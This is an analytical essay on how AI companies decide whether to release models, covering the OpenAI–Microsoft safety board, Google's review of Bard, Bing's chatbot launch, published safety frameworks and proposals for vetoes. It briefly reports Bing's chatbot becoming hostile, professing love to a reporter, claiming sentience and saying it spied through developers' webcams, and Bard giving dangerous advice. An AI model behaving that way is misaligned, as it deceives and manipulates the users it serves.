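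OpenAI's weak point was instead the decision about which models needed review. According to Murati, Altman said the rule did not apply to GPT-4 Turbo. Every review process has to exclude some models as too minor, and GPT-4 Turbo was close to that boundary because it was a new version of a model the DSB had already examined. Whoever interprets the boundary can avoid a review without access to any special machine and without openly breaking the rule. Altman's alleged appeal to the legal department would have been effective because most colleagues do not question the company lawyers' decisions.

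In each of the three disputes, the truth came out because someone happened to ask or tell. An employee spoke to McCauley after a meeting, Toner asked to see the paperwork, and Murati consulted the general counsel. The DSB did not automatically send reports to the directors. Other breaches may have gone unnoticed, or there may have been none and the DSB may have worked well for dozens of models and features that never made the news. People are much more likely to testify about a missing approval than about one that arrived on time, so we can't tell from these episodes how often the process failed.

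The companies' financial ties made enforcement even harder. Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023 and increased its claim on the company's future revenue, so both partners gained from a quick launch. When one of them broke the rule, the other had little to gain by objecting, particularly OpenAI, which could not easily punish the company that supplied its computers. A joint board is a good check when the partners' interests differ. OpenAI and Microsoft differed over details such as the timing of a test, but both wanted to get GPT-4 to customers soon.

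Toner and McCauley concluded from their time as directors that no AI company could be trusted to regulate itself, and they argued this in The Economist in May 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Their experience shows how one arrangement failed. It does not quite rule out a better one, in which the reviewers report to the directors without going through the chief executive and the penalty for a breach is agreed in advance. But OpenAI and Microsoft would have had to impose those terms on themselves while each hoped to sell the model as soon as possible, and Toner and McCauley have reason to doubt that companies in that position will do so.

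### What became of the board

Microsoft wrote in October 2023 that it expected the DSB's process to evolve, but it is not clear what the process became. Later documents from both companies describe each making its release decisions separately. In an update for the Paris AI summit of February 2025, OpenAI (2025) named two bodies of its own as the source of structured oversight, an internal Safety Advisory Group and a committee of its directors. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sets out the company's own procedure for deciding whether to deploy a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, groups the company's safeguards into containment during research, monitoring of internal use and protections at release, with no separate stage for a joint review.

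The partnership changed over the same period, and OpenAI's 2025 restructuring altered Microsoft's financial stake and its share of future revenue. Joint review made most sense when OpenAI relied on Microsoft for computing power and Microsoft relied on OpenAI for its most advanced models. The companies may have let the DSB lapse as they became less dependent on each other, or they may have continued it privately, perhaps under another name. No public record shows that the DSB still exists or that the companies formally closed it.

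## The chatbot launches of early 2023

More than a million people tried ChatGPT within five days of its release in November 2022. Three months earlier, Meta had released a similar chatbot, BlenderBot, which got a tepid response. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said it was boring "because it was made safe", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023).

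Executives now thought that a few weeks' delay could decide who won the market. In March 2023 Sam Schillace, a technology executive at Microsoft, wrote in an internal email that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long term. He added that worrying just then about things the company could fix later would be an "absolutely fatal error". *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a New York Times article, reported the email and drew on internal documents and 15 current and former employees of the two companies. At both companies, some of the staff who reviewed AI products for possible harms warned against the chatbots, but the companies launched them anyway.

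### Google's review of Bard

Under Google's written procedures, its reviewers could block a project. A Responsible Innovation team checked projects against the AI principles the company had adopted in 2018. Google's *Putting our AI Principles into practice* (2020), a presentation to a Japanese ministry, shows this team deciding whether a project could go ahead. A council of senior executives took over only when a difficult case could affect several products. Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, an undated summary, gives the same rule.

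The team sometimes blocked releases, including those of image generators and voice-synthesis systems that people could have used to make deepfakes, according to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* (Dave, 2024). But most product teams did not have to ask for a review. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) reports that most reviews ended in approval as long as the product team applied the reviewers' suggestions. LaMDA, the model behind Bard, had been through eleven reviews by then.

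In December 2022, Google's leaders declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), based on internal documents and 18 current and former workers, reports that the leaders decided the public might forgive a product's faults if Google called it an "experiment". Jen Gennai, who led the Responsible Innovation team, told her team that month that it might have to compromise. Google scored products on their readiness for launch. Engineers still had to reach 100% on child safety, but Gennai suggested that 80 or 85% might be enough on fairness. Managers told staff responsible for safety and ethics not to obstruct the new AI tools or try to kill them.

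Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, took a similar message to the Advanced Technology Review Council, a powerful group of research and safety executives. Gennai, who attended the meeting, described it to her staff in a recording that The New York Times reviewed. She recalled that Walker told the executives releasing AI was the company's priority, asked for their concerns and said, "Let's get in line." Some of them answered that they would keep to their safety standards.

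Shortly before the launch, Google asked employees to try Bard. One called it "a pathological liar" and another "cringe-worthy". A third found that its instructions for landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and a fourth that its scuba advice would probably kill or seriously injure someone. In February, an employee had already posted in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, and many agreed with it. These were ordinary employees who had no formal say in the launch.

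In March, two members of Gennai's team submitted their risk evaluation for the formal review. They believed Bard was not ready, even with its safeguards, and recommended blocking the launch. According to two people familiar with the process, Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg, also citing people familiar with the matter, reported that she had overruled the evaluation. Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March.

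Gennai disputes part of this. She told The New York Times that she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms". She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone, and that she had passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. She did not deny removing the recommendation. She said reviewers were not supposed to say whether Bard should go ahead, because it was an experiment.

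The two sides therefore nearly agree on the main fact, but they still dispute whether Gennai made the risks look milder. Her reply does not settle this, since someone can lengthen a list of risks while softening each one. Only the two versions of the document would show who is right. How much the senior leaders knew is also unclear. They almost certainly knew of the general unease about Bard, and Google said it had limited the release because of those debates. But a leader who reads a list of risks may not realise that the people who compiled it wanted to stop the launch.

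Calling Bard an "experiment" therefore lowered the public's expectations and also took away the reviewers' power to decide on the launch and their right to give an opinion on it. Google could argue that executives would have decided anyway under the 2020 rule, since a chatbot built on LaMDA might affect several products. That would justify sending the case to executives, but not removing the reviewers' advice. A year earlier, the reviewers might have had the right to sign off on a product like Bard, but by March 2023 their review was only advisory and could not cover the launch itself. Altman's alleged claim that GPT-4 Turbo didn't need to go through the Deployment Safety Board would have taken the decision away from reviewers in much the same way.

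The review still affected the product. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) says testing led the company to restrict Bard from presenting itself as human, though it does not mention the recommendation to block the launch. The launch announcement, *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023), said that people in the United States and Britain could sign up, that Google had capped the number of exchanges in a conversation, and that Bard would get things wrong. It gave the example of a scientific name Bard had invented for a houseplant. This was a conditional release, in the terms used earlier. Investors seemed to like it, and shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose almost 4% after the announcement (Small, 2023, *‘Things Will Go Wrong.’ Google Releases Its Chatbot Bard With Caution*).

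Google's reviewers carried out more than 500 reviews in 2023, over twice as many as in 2022. In January 2024 Gennai left her post and Google split her team of about 30, moving nine in ten of them to the department that fights abuse of its services. A spokesman told Dave that the change would strengthen the work. Some staff said nobody had told them how Google would handle reviews after the change.

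### Bing's chatbot

Microsoft launched its chatbot on 7 February 2023, six weeks before Google, as part of a new version of its search engine, Bing. Microsoft started with a waiting list and planned to let in millions of people within weeks. It said it wanted real-world feedback to improve the models.

About nine months earlier, ethicists and other employees at Microsoft had written that the technology behind the planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation, weaken people's critical thinking and erode the factual basis of modern society. Some argued that a search engine was an especially bad place for a chatbot that sometimes stated falsehoods. Ethics staff working on the product also asked what data OpenAI had used to build its systems and got no answer, three people involved told The New York Times. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, replied that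 key people had access to the data and that the company had made the chatbot more accurate by linking it to search results.

These warnings did not include the problem that embarrassed Microsoft. Within days of the launch, users found that Bing could become hostile or very strange in long conversations. It told a reporter at The Verge that it had controlled its developers' webcams without their knowledge. It told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and that he did not love his wife, according to *Bing Unbound*, a roundup by the education company DeepLearning.AI. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing’s ChatGPT mode can send it haywire* adds that Bing had claimed to be sentient, pleaded for help, and angrily ended chats when users questioned its answers.

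In mid-February, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* blog acknowledged that chats of 15 or more questions could provoke replies outside the "designed tone". The company blamed the model's losing track of which question it was answering and its tendency to copy the user's manner. On 17 February, ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited users to five questions and answers per conversation and 50 per day. gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day* notes that there had been no limit before. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* post announcing the change said that the vast majority of users found what they wanted within five turns.

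Microsoft had been dismantling one of its largest ethics teams. In October 2022 it moved most of the Ethics and Society group to other parts of the company and kept a few people, who joined the Bing team's daily meetings. After the launch, those employees documented the risk that users might depend on the chatbot, believe its mistakes or take it for a person. Microsoft laid them off in mid-March. Crampton said hundreds of other employees still worked on ethics, but five current and former employees said the company had not consistently enforced her office's guidelines.

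Reviewers had little effect at either company, but for different reasons. Google's reviewers had a specific finding about a finished product, and a manager removed their conclusion before the decision. At Microsoft, the early warnings were about society as a whole, so they identified little that the people running the launch could fix by February. The fault that needed fixing was discovered only after the public had the product. Google could have solved its problem by sending executives the reviewers' original text alongside Gennai's version. Microsoft needed more testing of long conversations and someone with the power to delay the launch until that testing was done.

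### Learning from a limited release

Both companies defended their launches as a way to learn. Microsoft said it could not improve the product "solely in the lab". When it first relaxed the limits, Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing and Edge* that internal testing would not typically have found such long and intricate chats, and that it was running a public preview precisely to find unusual cases. Hsiao and Collins likewise called feedback from more people the next critical step in improving Bard.

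This argument has some merit, because staff tend to test the uses they have in mind, and customers have others. OpenAI had found with GPT-3 that the most common abuses were not the ones it had feared. Many people treated Bing as entertainment, a use that Microsoft admitted it "didn't fully envision". A review before launch can hardly assess a use nobody has thought of. The preview exposed the fault within about a week, and Microsoft could respond while many people were still on the waiting list.

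But a tester could have found the fault by asking 15 questions in an afternoon. Microsoft also had reason to expect users to provoke the chatbot, because it had withdrawn an earlier one, Tay, after users nudged it into racist replies. It had also already tried an early GPT-4 on Bing users in India. If most people needed only five turns, a five-turn limit on the first day would hardly have affected them. Microsoft could then have raised the limit step by step with small groups and found the same problem while exposing fewer people to it. The benefits of a public test justify releasing the chatbot to some users, but not without a limit on conversation length.

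Google set a limit from the start, a month after Microsoft had imposed one. Google may have learned from Microsoft's trouble. If so, Microsoft's public test helped make Google's chatbot safer.

The defence is much weaker for Bard, because Google's staff had already found the faults, and the company's own launch announcement included an example of Bard making things up. Google needed to argue instead that these known faults were tolerable in a small, clearly labelled trial, and it could reasonably have done so. ChatGPT and Bing were already giving out false answers, some people at Google thought Bard was safer than either, and pilots were unlikely to ask a chatbot how to land. Holding Bard back would have spared the public very little. But whether a known risk is tolerable is a matter of judgement, and Google had told its reviewers not to give an opinion on that question.

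A short public test also misses harm that builds up slowly. Microsoft reported that 71% of ratings on Bing's AI-powered answers in the first week were positive. Someone who believes a false answer may well give it a thumbs up. The ratings could show that a chatbot was rude, because people notice rudeness and complain, but not whether its users were losing the habit of checking facts, which was closer to what the ethicists had warned about in 2022.

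Neither company said beforehand what result would make it end its trial or stop expanding it. Users asked for longer chats, and within days Microsoft raised the limit from five turns to six. By March it was ten, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat limits have been raised to 10 chats per session*, and the company later tested 20. Microsoft was also fixing the model, for example by adding a choice of tones, so the higher limits may have been safe. But the people who ran the product made the decision, and they heard every day from customers who wanted more of it.

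Google announced soon after Bard's release that it would bring generative AI to its search engine. When it put AI summaries at the top of search results more widely in 2024, their errors drew so much criticism that it reportedly cut back on the summaries. In June 2024, Microsoft delayed the broad release of a Windows feature called Recall over privacy and security concerns. Axios' *Big tech companies trip in race to take AI mainstream* (2024) attributed both companies' troubles to flaws they had already known about.

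## Who decides under the companies' written rules, 2023–2026

During the disputes over GPT-4 Turbo and Bard, outsiders could not read the rules the companies were supposed to follow. That began to change in September 2023, when Anthropic published the first safety framework. By early 2026 eleven other companies had written their own, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI. California and the European Union now require such documents.

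The frameworks' passages on decisions are short, and OpenAI's is in an appendix, but they determine what a worried tester can do. Readers need to learn from them who tests the model, who makes a recommendation, who decides, who can reverse the decision, and what happens to a dangerous model by default.

### OpenAI's chief executive and the Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI published its first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, in December 2023, a month after Altman's brief dismissal. Under it, a Preparedness team tested each model and rated its risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and acting without human direction. The team reported every month to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a panel of staff from across the company. The SAG weighed the evidence, and its chair sent the case and a draft of the next steps to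 "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive had chosen. Leadership made the final decision, but the board of directors could reverse it or order a different one.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) could only advise. Leadership appointed its members and chair, and membership rotated yearly. OpenAI told the group to recommend measures that disrupted the company as little as safety allowed, with a pause as the last resort. OpenAI also said that leadership could decide without the SAG, so the group could not "filibuster" a launch by leaving its work unfinished.

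Under the default rule in OpenAI's framework, the company could release a model only if its risk was medium or lower with safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if the risk was high or lower. But leadership also had the last word on the ratings, so a chief executive who wanted to launch a model could decide whether its risk counted as medium. In the two worked examples that end the framework, the reviewers, the chief executive and the board all agree.

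In April 2025 OpenAI replaced this text but kept the same chain of command. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs, before release, safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI committed to halting development until it had specified them.

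OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) assesses whether the safeguards are good enough. It also decides whether a borderline model falls under the framework, a power that would have mattered in the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo. But the SAG's recommendations go to the chief executive or a delegate, who decides whether to launch and may accept any remaining risk.

OpenAI's promise not to deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks therefore depends on one person's view of what is sufficient. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) bases the conclusion in its title on an analysis of which actions the wording demands, encourages, allows or refuses. A company could meet the paper's standard only by giving up its own discretion, but the conclusion about the text is correct. A chief executive who launched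 a model against the SAG's advice, believing the safeguards to be adequate, would not have broken the framework.

The 2025 version also promised the directors less. In 2023 OpenAI had said that the board would receive the relevant documents and the monthly report without having to ask, and that leadership would consult the board about appointments to the SAG. The 2025 rules on decisions include none of these promises. A board committee gets "visibility into processes" and can require reports. OpenAI may well send the directors as much as before, but under the new text they again have to ask for more of the information themselves. Toner had discovered the missing approvals for GPT-4's features only by asking for the paperwork.

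### If a rival releases something dangerous

In 2025, OpenAI also added a clause that lets it lower its own requirements in an area where another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

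The reasoning is that withholding a model protects people less once the same dangerous help is available elsewhere. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to make a nerve agent, a second model with stricter filters adds little danger. The conditions also provide some safeguard, particularly the public announcement, which would let outsiders challenge OpenAI's assessment of its rival.

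But the clause gives the most careless company some influence over everyone else's standards. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of ten and OpenAI required an eight. If a rival launched with a three, OpenAI could drop to a four and still be the more protective of the two. The chief executive would decide whether a four was enough, and an OpenAI reviewer who thought it was too low would have to argue about the whole world's level of risk, which is much harder to measure than the model being tested.

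### The board committee that can halt a release

OpenAI's directors set up a Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024. Its role was to make recommendations to the full board, and its four directors included Sam Altman, the chief executive (OpenAI, 2024). Five senior technical staff, including the heads of preparedness and security, also joined. Altman had an obvious conflict of interest because the committee advised the board on his own launches.

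In September 2024, OpenAI removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, from its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and made the SSC an independent oversight committee. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The committee gained the authority, "along with the full board", to delay a release, but it was unclear whether the four members could do so without the rest of the board.

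In October 2025, OpenAI made commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. It needed them not to object to its plan to turn the business under its nonprofit into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Under the commitments, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) remains a committee of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The SSC can require safeguards, including halting a release, even when the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. When the business's directors deal with safety and security, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. Kolter, who chairs the SSC, sits on the Foundation's board and may attend the business's board meetings only as an observer.

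On paper, the SSC's power is the strongest check on a launch at OpenAI. The committee can block a launch without showing that a model has crossed a threshold. Unlike with an ordinary company policy, OpenAI would risk trouble with two law enforcement officials if it quietly abolished that power.

Still, this is a power to reverse decisions, so the model launches if the committee does nothing. Its four members had other careers and no testing staff, so they depended on what the company told them. Most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the board of the business. The SSC is well placed to stop a launch that alarms the company's own safety staff, if it hears of their concerns, but it would struggle to notice a danger that the staff have missed or that a manager has played down.

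### The allocation of responsibility

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, mainly to satisfy the new laws. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the new text applied parts of it to specific legal duties. (Microsoft's framework has the same title, the Frontier Governance Framework.)

Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI by default does not deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough. The document also covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

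In a section headed "Allocation of responsibility for risk management", OpenAI names two legal entities but not the people who decide. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the EU's code of practice. The Irish company's directors oversee the risks for EU purposes, but OpenAI does not say whether they could refuse a launch in Europe. For details of how it governs deployment, OpenAI refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework, which dates from six months before the agreements with the attorneys general. Appendix B says that the board may reverse a decision, but does not mention that the SSC can halt a release.

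The legal entities matter because a regulator needs someone to fine, but the section doesn't tell a tester with a bad result which person can stop the launch.

OpenAI has also been inconsistent about who can change the rules. In September 2024 it said the SSC would approve an integrated safety framework for its launches. Under the 2025 text, the SAG recommends changes to the Preparedness Framework and leadership decides on them, as it does on launches. Under the 2026 text, the legal department runs the process, and staff present important changes to the SSC "for oversight". A chief executive can therefore propose rewriting an inconvenient rule, though the board has the power to step in.

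By the summer of 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules again. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, linked the rewrite to the discovery that the Astra model was close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the model Critical, the first of the company's models to reach that level. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and said the company was working on a framework to codify the practice.

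It also became unclear who did the testing at OpenAI. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI maintained that the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Disbanding the team would not have broken the rules on decisions, because Appendix B of the 2025 rules does not mention it. The 2023 rules had given the team a long list of duties.

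### Anthropic's two deciders

Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2026) listed version 3.4, in force since 8 July, as current on 2 December 2026. Its rules on decisions centre on a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months to cover all its public models and some internal ones.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's experts assess the risks and draft a report, which other staff criticise. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the report, the internal criticism and the decision only afterwards. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and help to choose its directors. The board and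 the Trust must approve a report only when the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway.

This requirement compares well with OpenAI's clause about rivals, under which the chief executive decides. The people who compete with other companies are the most tempted to use those competitors to excuse a risk, so it makes sense to involve other people in the decision.

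The officer's position is also stronger than the SAG's. The officer has a lot of influence through interpreting the policy and overseeing the resources for carrying it out. The officer's duties also include approving relevant decisions on development and deployment, which seems to mean that a launch needs two people to agree, one of whom has safety as a job. But Anthropic does not say what happens if the two disagree, or who appoints and dismisses the officer. If the chief executive can replace the officer, the approval is a weaker check.

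The timetable leaves another gap, because Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each new model and can launch one between reports. If the new model is significantly more capable than those already analysed, Anthropic must publish an analysis of the new risks, but only the full report requires internal criticism and notice to the board. Outside reviewers, where the policy requires them, receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, by which time the chief executive and the officer have usually decided.

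Staff have some protection if they think the company is breaking its own policy. They can report anonymously, the board receives a summary every quarter, and a complaint about the officer must go to at least one director. The board must also approve changes to the policy, after consulting the Trust. OpenAI's framework has no such requirement.

### When Anthropic promised to wait

Anthropic's most disputed change was to its rules on when it would delay a model. The original policy set protections for each level of dangerous ability and committed the company to pausing development and deployment if those protections were not ready in time. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* said that if a model needed stronger protections than Anthropic could put in place immediately, the company would act promptly to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level.

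Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, replaced the general commitment with two narrower ones. Both apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined at the time as those able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The company will delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay such a model if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a strong argument that the competitor's models are safe. That delay lasts until Anthropic's protections are at least as good as theirs.

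Neither commitment covers the situation people worry about most, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic left it out on purpose. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models, and the world might end up less safe. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

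The company gave another reason, concerning the behaviour of its own staff. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed a high threshold would trigger very expensive protections or even a pause. Williams and Freund explain that this gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one. Events that month make the worry more concrete. On 10 February, two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. The company still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, so it was not hiding the problem. Version 3.0 then abolished that threshold, along with the duty to make a full case for safety once a model had crossed it.

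The dates fit both a trusting reading, that Anthropic honestly retired a measure that had stopped working, and a sceptical one, that it removed a commitment just as keeping it was about to become burdensome.

Williams and Freund at first criticized Anthropic for dropping its commitment to pause, but came to accept the change in part. They feared it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have shown the public how serious the danger was in a way that a written report cannot. They worried that other companies would copy the weaker promise but not the new reports that came with it. But they pointed out that the old commitment had been weaker than many people believed. The first version allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, and the second let Anthropic lower its protections if another developer was about to pass the same threshold without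 equivalent protections. They thought it unlikely that the company would ever have paused, and preferred an honest statement of what it would do.

A company can argue that dropping a promise it might break is more honest, but doing so leaves its safety staff with less to appeal to. Before February 2026, an employee who wanted a delay could point to a public promise, and executives would have had to invoke an exception and defend it. Now the employee has to persuade them that a delay is wise.

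Anthropic has since made its policy somewhat stronger again. In April 2026 it clarified that it could pause in other circumstances too, and the current text adds that it "would strongly consider" doing so. It also let the Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers. In July, however, it narrowed guaranteed internal access to the fully unredacted report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Although the policy no longer promised a pause in most circumstances, Anthropic's chief executive announced on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

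### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The other large developers say less about who decides. In 2025, their rules ranged from a required approval at Google DeepMind to almost nothing on this question at xAI. Later revisions may differ.

On paper, Google DeepMind has the strictest of the four rules, which requires approval of a safety case. Internal councils give that approval, and Google's leadership can change their membership. The company's history shows the danger, since its Responsible Innovation team could also block projects until Google called Bard an experiment.

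Meta sorted models by risk. It would stop developing a "critical" model, withhold a "high" one, and release a "moderate" one with suitable protections. A leadership team decided whether to approve a release, ask for more tests or require more protections. A model counted as critical only if it would uniquely enable a catastrophe, so a model that offered only what people could get elsewhere might not qualify.

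At Microsoft, staff sent the test results and a recommendation to the executives in charge of AI governance, who made the final decision or delegated it. In the recommendation, staff had to argue that the benefits outweighed the remaining risk. Microsoft also said it would pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce.

xAI planned to assign "risk owners" to areas such as weapons and cyberattacks and set numerical targets for some tests. It did not clearly identify anyone whose approval a launch needed.

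| Company | Who tests | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse | Default for a model past a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety staff | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | Board; the SSC can halt a release | No launch until safeguards are sufficient, in the chief executive's judgement |
| Anthropic | Internal experts | The experts, with criticism from other staff | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No specific power in the policy; board and Trust must approve some reports | Set protections for some abilities; promised delay in two situations |
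| Google DeepMind | Safety staff | Staff who write the safety case | Internal governance body | Not specified | No launch until the body approves |
| Meta | Research and product teams | The teams and other reviewers | Leadership team | Not specified | No release at "high"; development stops at "critical" |
| Microsoft | Internal evaluators | Staff who prepare the case | Executives or delegates | Not specified | Pause if the risk cannot be sufficiently reduced |
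| xAI | Company staff | Not specified | Not clearly specified | Not specified | Not clearly specified |

A board can normally overrule a chief executive even if the company's safety framework doesn't mention it, so "not specified" does not mean "nobody". But a director who relies on general company law to stop a launch may first have to argue that the board should be involved, whereas OpenAI's directors can cite a written power.

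None of these texts gives the testers a veto. At OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, executives who are also responsible for the business make the decision. Anthropic comes closest to an exception, because one officer's approval appears to be necessary. At Google DeepMind, the answer depends on who sits on its councils.

### Zvi Mowshowitz's case for more vetoes

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected to this arrangement when OpenAI first proposed it. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, he welcomed the board's right to reverse decisions, since it gave directors an option short of firing the chief executive. But he noted that OpenAI treated decisions to go ahead and decisions to stop the same way, with leadership making either one and the board able to reverse it. He wanted stopping to be easier, because a mistaken launch might cause a catastrophe, while a mistaken delay loses the company time and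 money.

He proposed that all four groups (the Preparedness team, the SAG, leadership and the board) should have to approve a potentially risky launch, or continued development of a model past a checkpoint. Leadership would still make reasonable everyday decisions, and people could disagree without using their veto. Each group could also halt everything in an emergency until the company had thought the matter through.

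His example was the space shuttle Challenger. The night before the launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, warned that rubber seals might fail in the cold. NASA managers objected, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven crew members. Mowshowitz argued that the engineers could only advise people under political pressure, and that a veto would have prevented the disaster.

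He is probably right about the engineers, but Thiokol as a company did have something close to a veto, because NASA had asked it for a signed recommendation. Its managers gave that veto up under pressure from NASA, an important customer. The veto he proposes for "the Preparedness team" could fail in the same way if the head of the team holds it and the chief executive can replace the head. The engineers who understood the seals could have stopped the Challenger launch only if they had held the right to refuse themselves and no manager could sign for them.

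There is a serious case for leaving the decision to one executive. Everyone then knows whom to blame if a launch goes wrong, which gives the executive a reason to read the evidence carefully. When four groups have to sign off, each may assume that another has checked the evidence. An executive can also weigh a model's risks against its benefits, including defence against hackers, while a safety reviewer may gain nothing from approving a launch and risk a great deal.

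Giving several groups a veto stops more dangerous models but also blocks more safe ones. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each group would wrongly block a safe model 10% of the time and wrongly approve a dangerous one 50% of the time. A single group would approve half of the dangerous models. Four independent groups, each with a veto, would let through only about 6% (half of a half of a half of a half), but they would also block about 34% of the safe models. A company racing its competitors would not tolerate that for long and would look for ways to exempt models from review, as OpenAI allegedly did with GPT-4 Turbo.

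The four groups' decisions would also not be independent, because the SAG, leadership and the board all rely largely on the testers' report, and an error in it could mislead all three. Additional vetoes would then stop fewer dangerous models than calculated. They would help most when the testers have found the danger and someone above them wants to ignore it.

The most worrying objection is that vetoes could lead testers to understate their findings. If writing "this model is dangerous" automatically stops a launch that hundreds of colleagues have worked on, a tester may write "further study would be useful" instead. Anthropic's worry about its burdensome thresholds is evidence that such pressure exists. But removing the veto would not end this pressure. Google's reviewers could not block Bard, yet their manager reportedly softened their findings. Staff may also put less effort into a difficult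 finding if they expect the chief executive to ignore it.

On balance, Mowshowitz's account of the problem is better than his proposed solution. Four vetoes over every risky launch would cause too many delays and give the company too many reasons to evade the process. One veto, held by someone the chief executive cannot dismiss, would provide much of the protection with fewer of these problems. A time limit would address the concern that the reviewer could stall a launch. The reviewer might have two weeks to give written reasons, after which only the board could let the launch go ahead.

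Williams and Freund suggested an even simpler rule for Anthropic, requiring the board to approve any model above a certain level of capability before the company deploys it. Executives would still control ordinary releases, but if the board failed to meet, the launch of the few most dangerous models would be delayed instead of going ahead.

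## Shortened tests and overruled warnings, 2024–2025

OpenAI's first safety framework gave testers a formal role before a launch but did not guarantee them time to do the work. When OpenAI first applied the framework to a major new model, in the spring of 2024, its leaders had already set the launch date, and the testers had about a week to finish.

### GPT-4o's week of testing

On 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference, OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a model that could handle speech and images as well as text and would power ChatGPT. *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) cites people familiar with the launch who said OpenAI had picked the date to draw attention away from Google. OpenAI replied that only its own safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model.

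The testers' complaints became public that July, in a Washington Post report that the Sun Journal republished. Three people described pressure to rush through the new tests for catastrophic risks to meet the launch date. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited employees to a party to celebrate the launch before the tests began.

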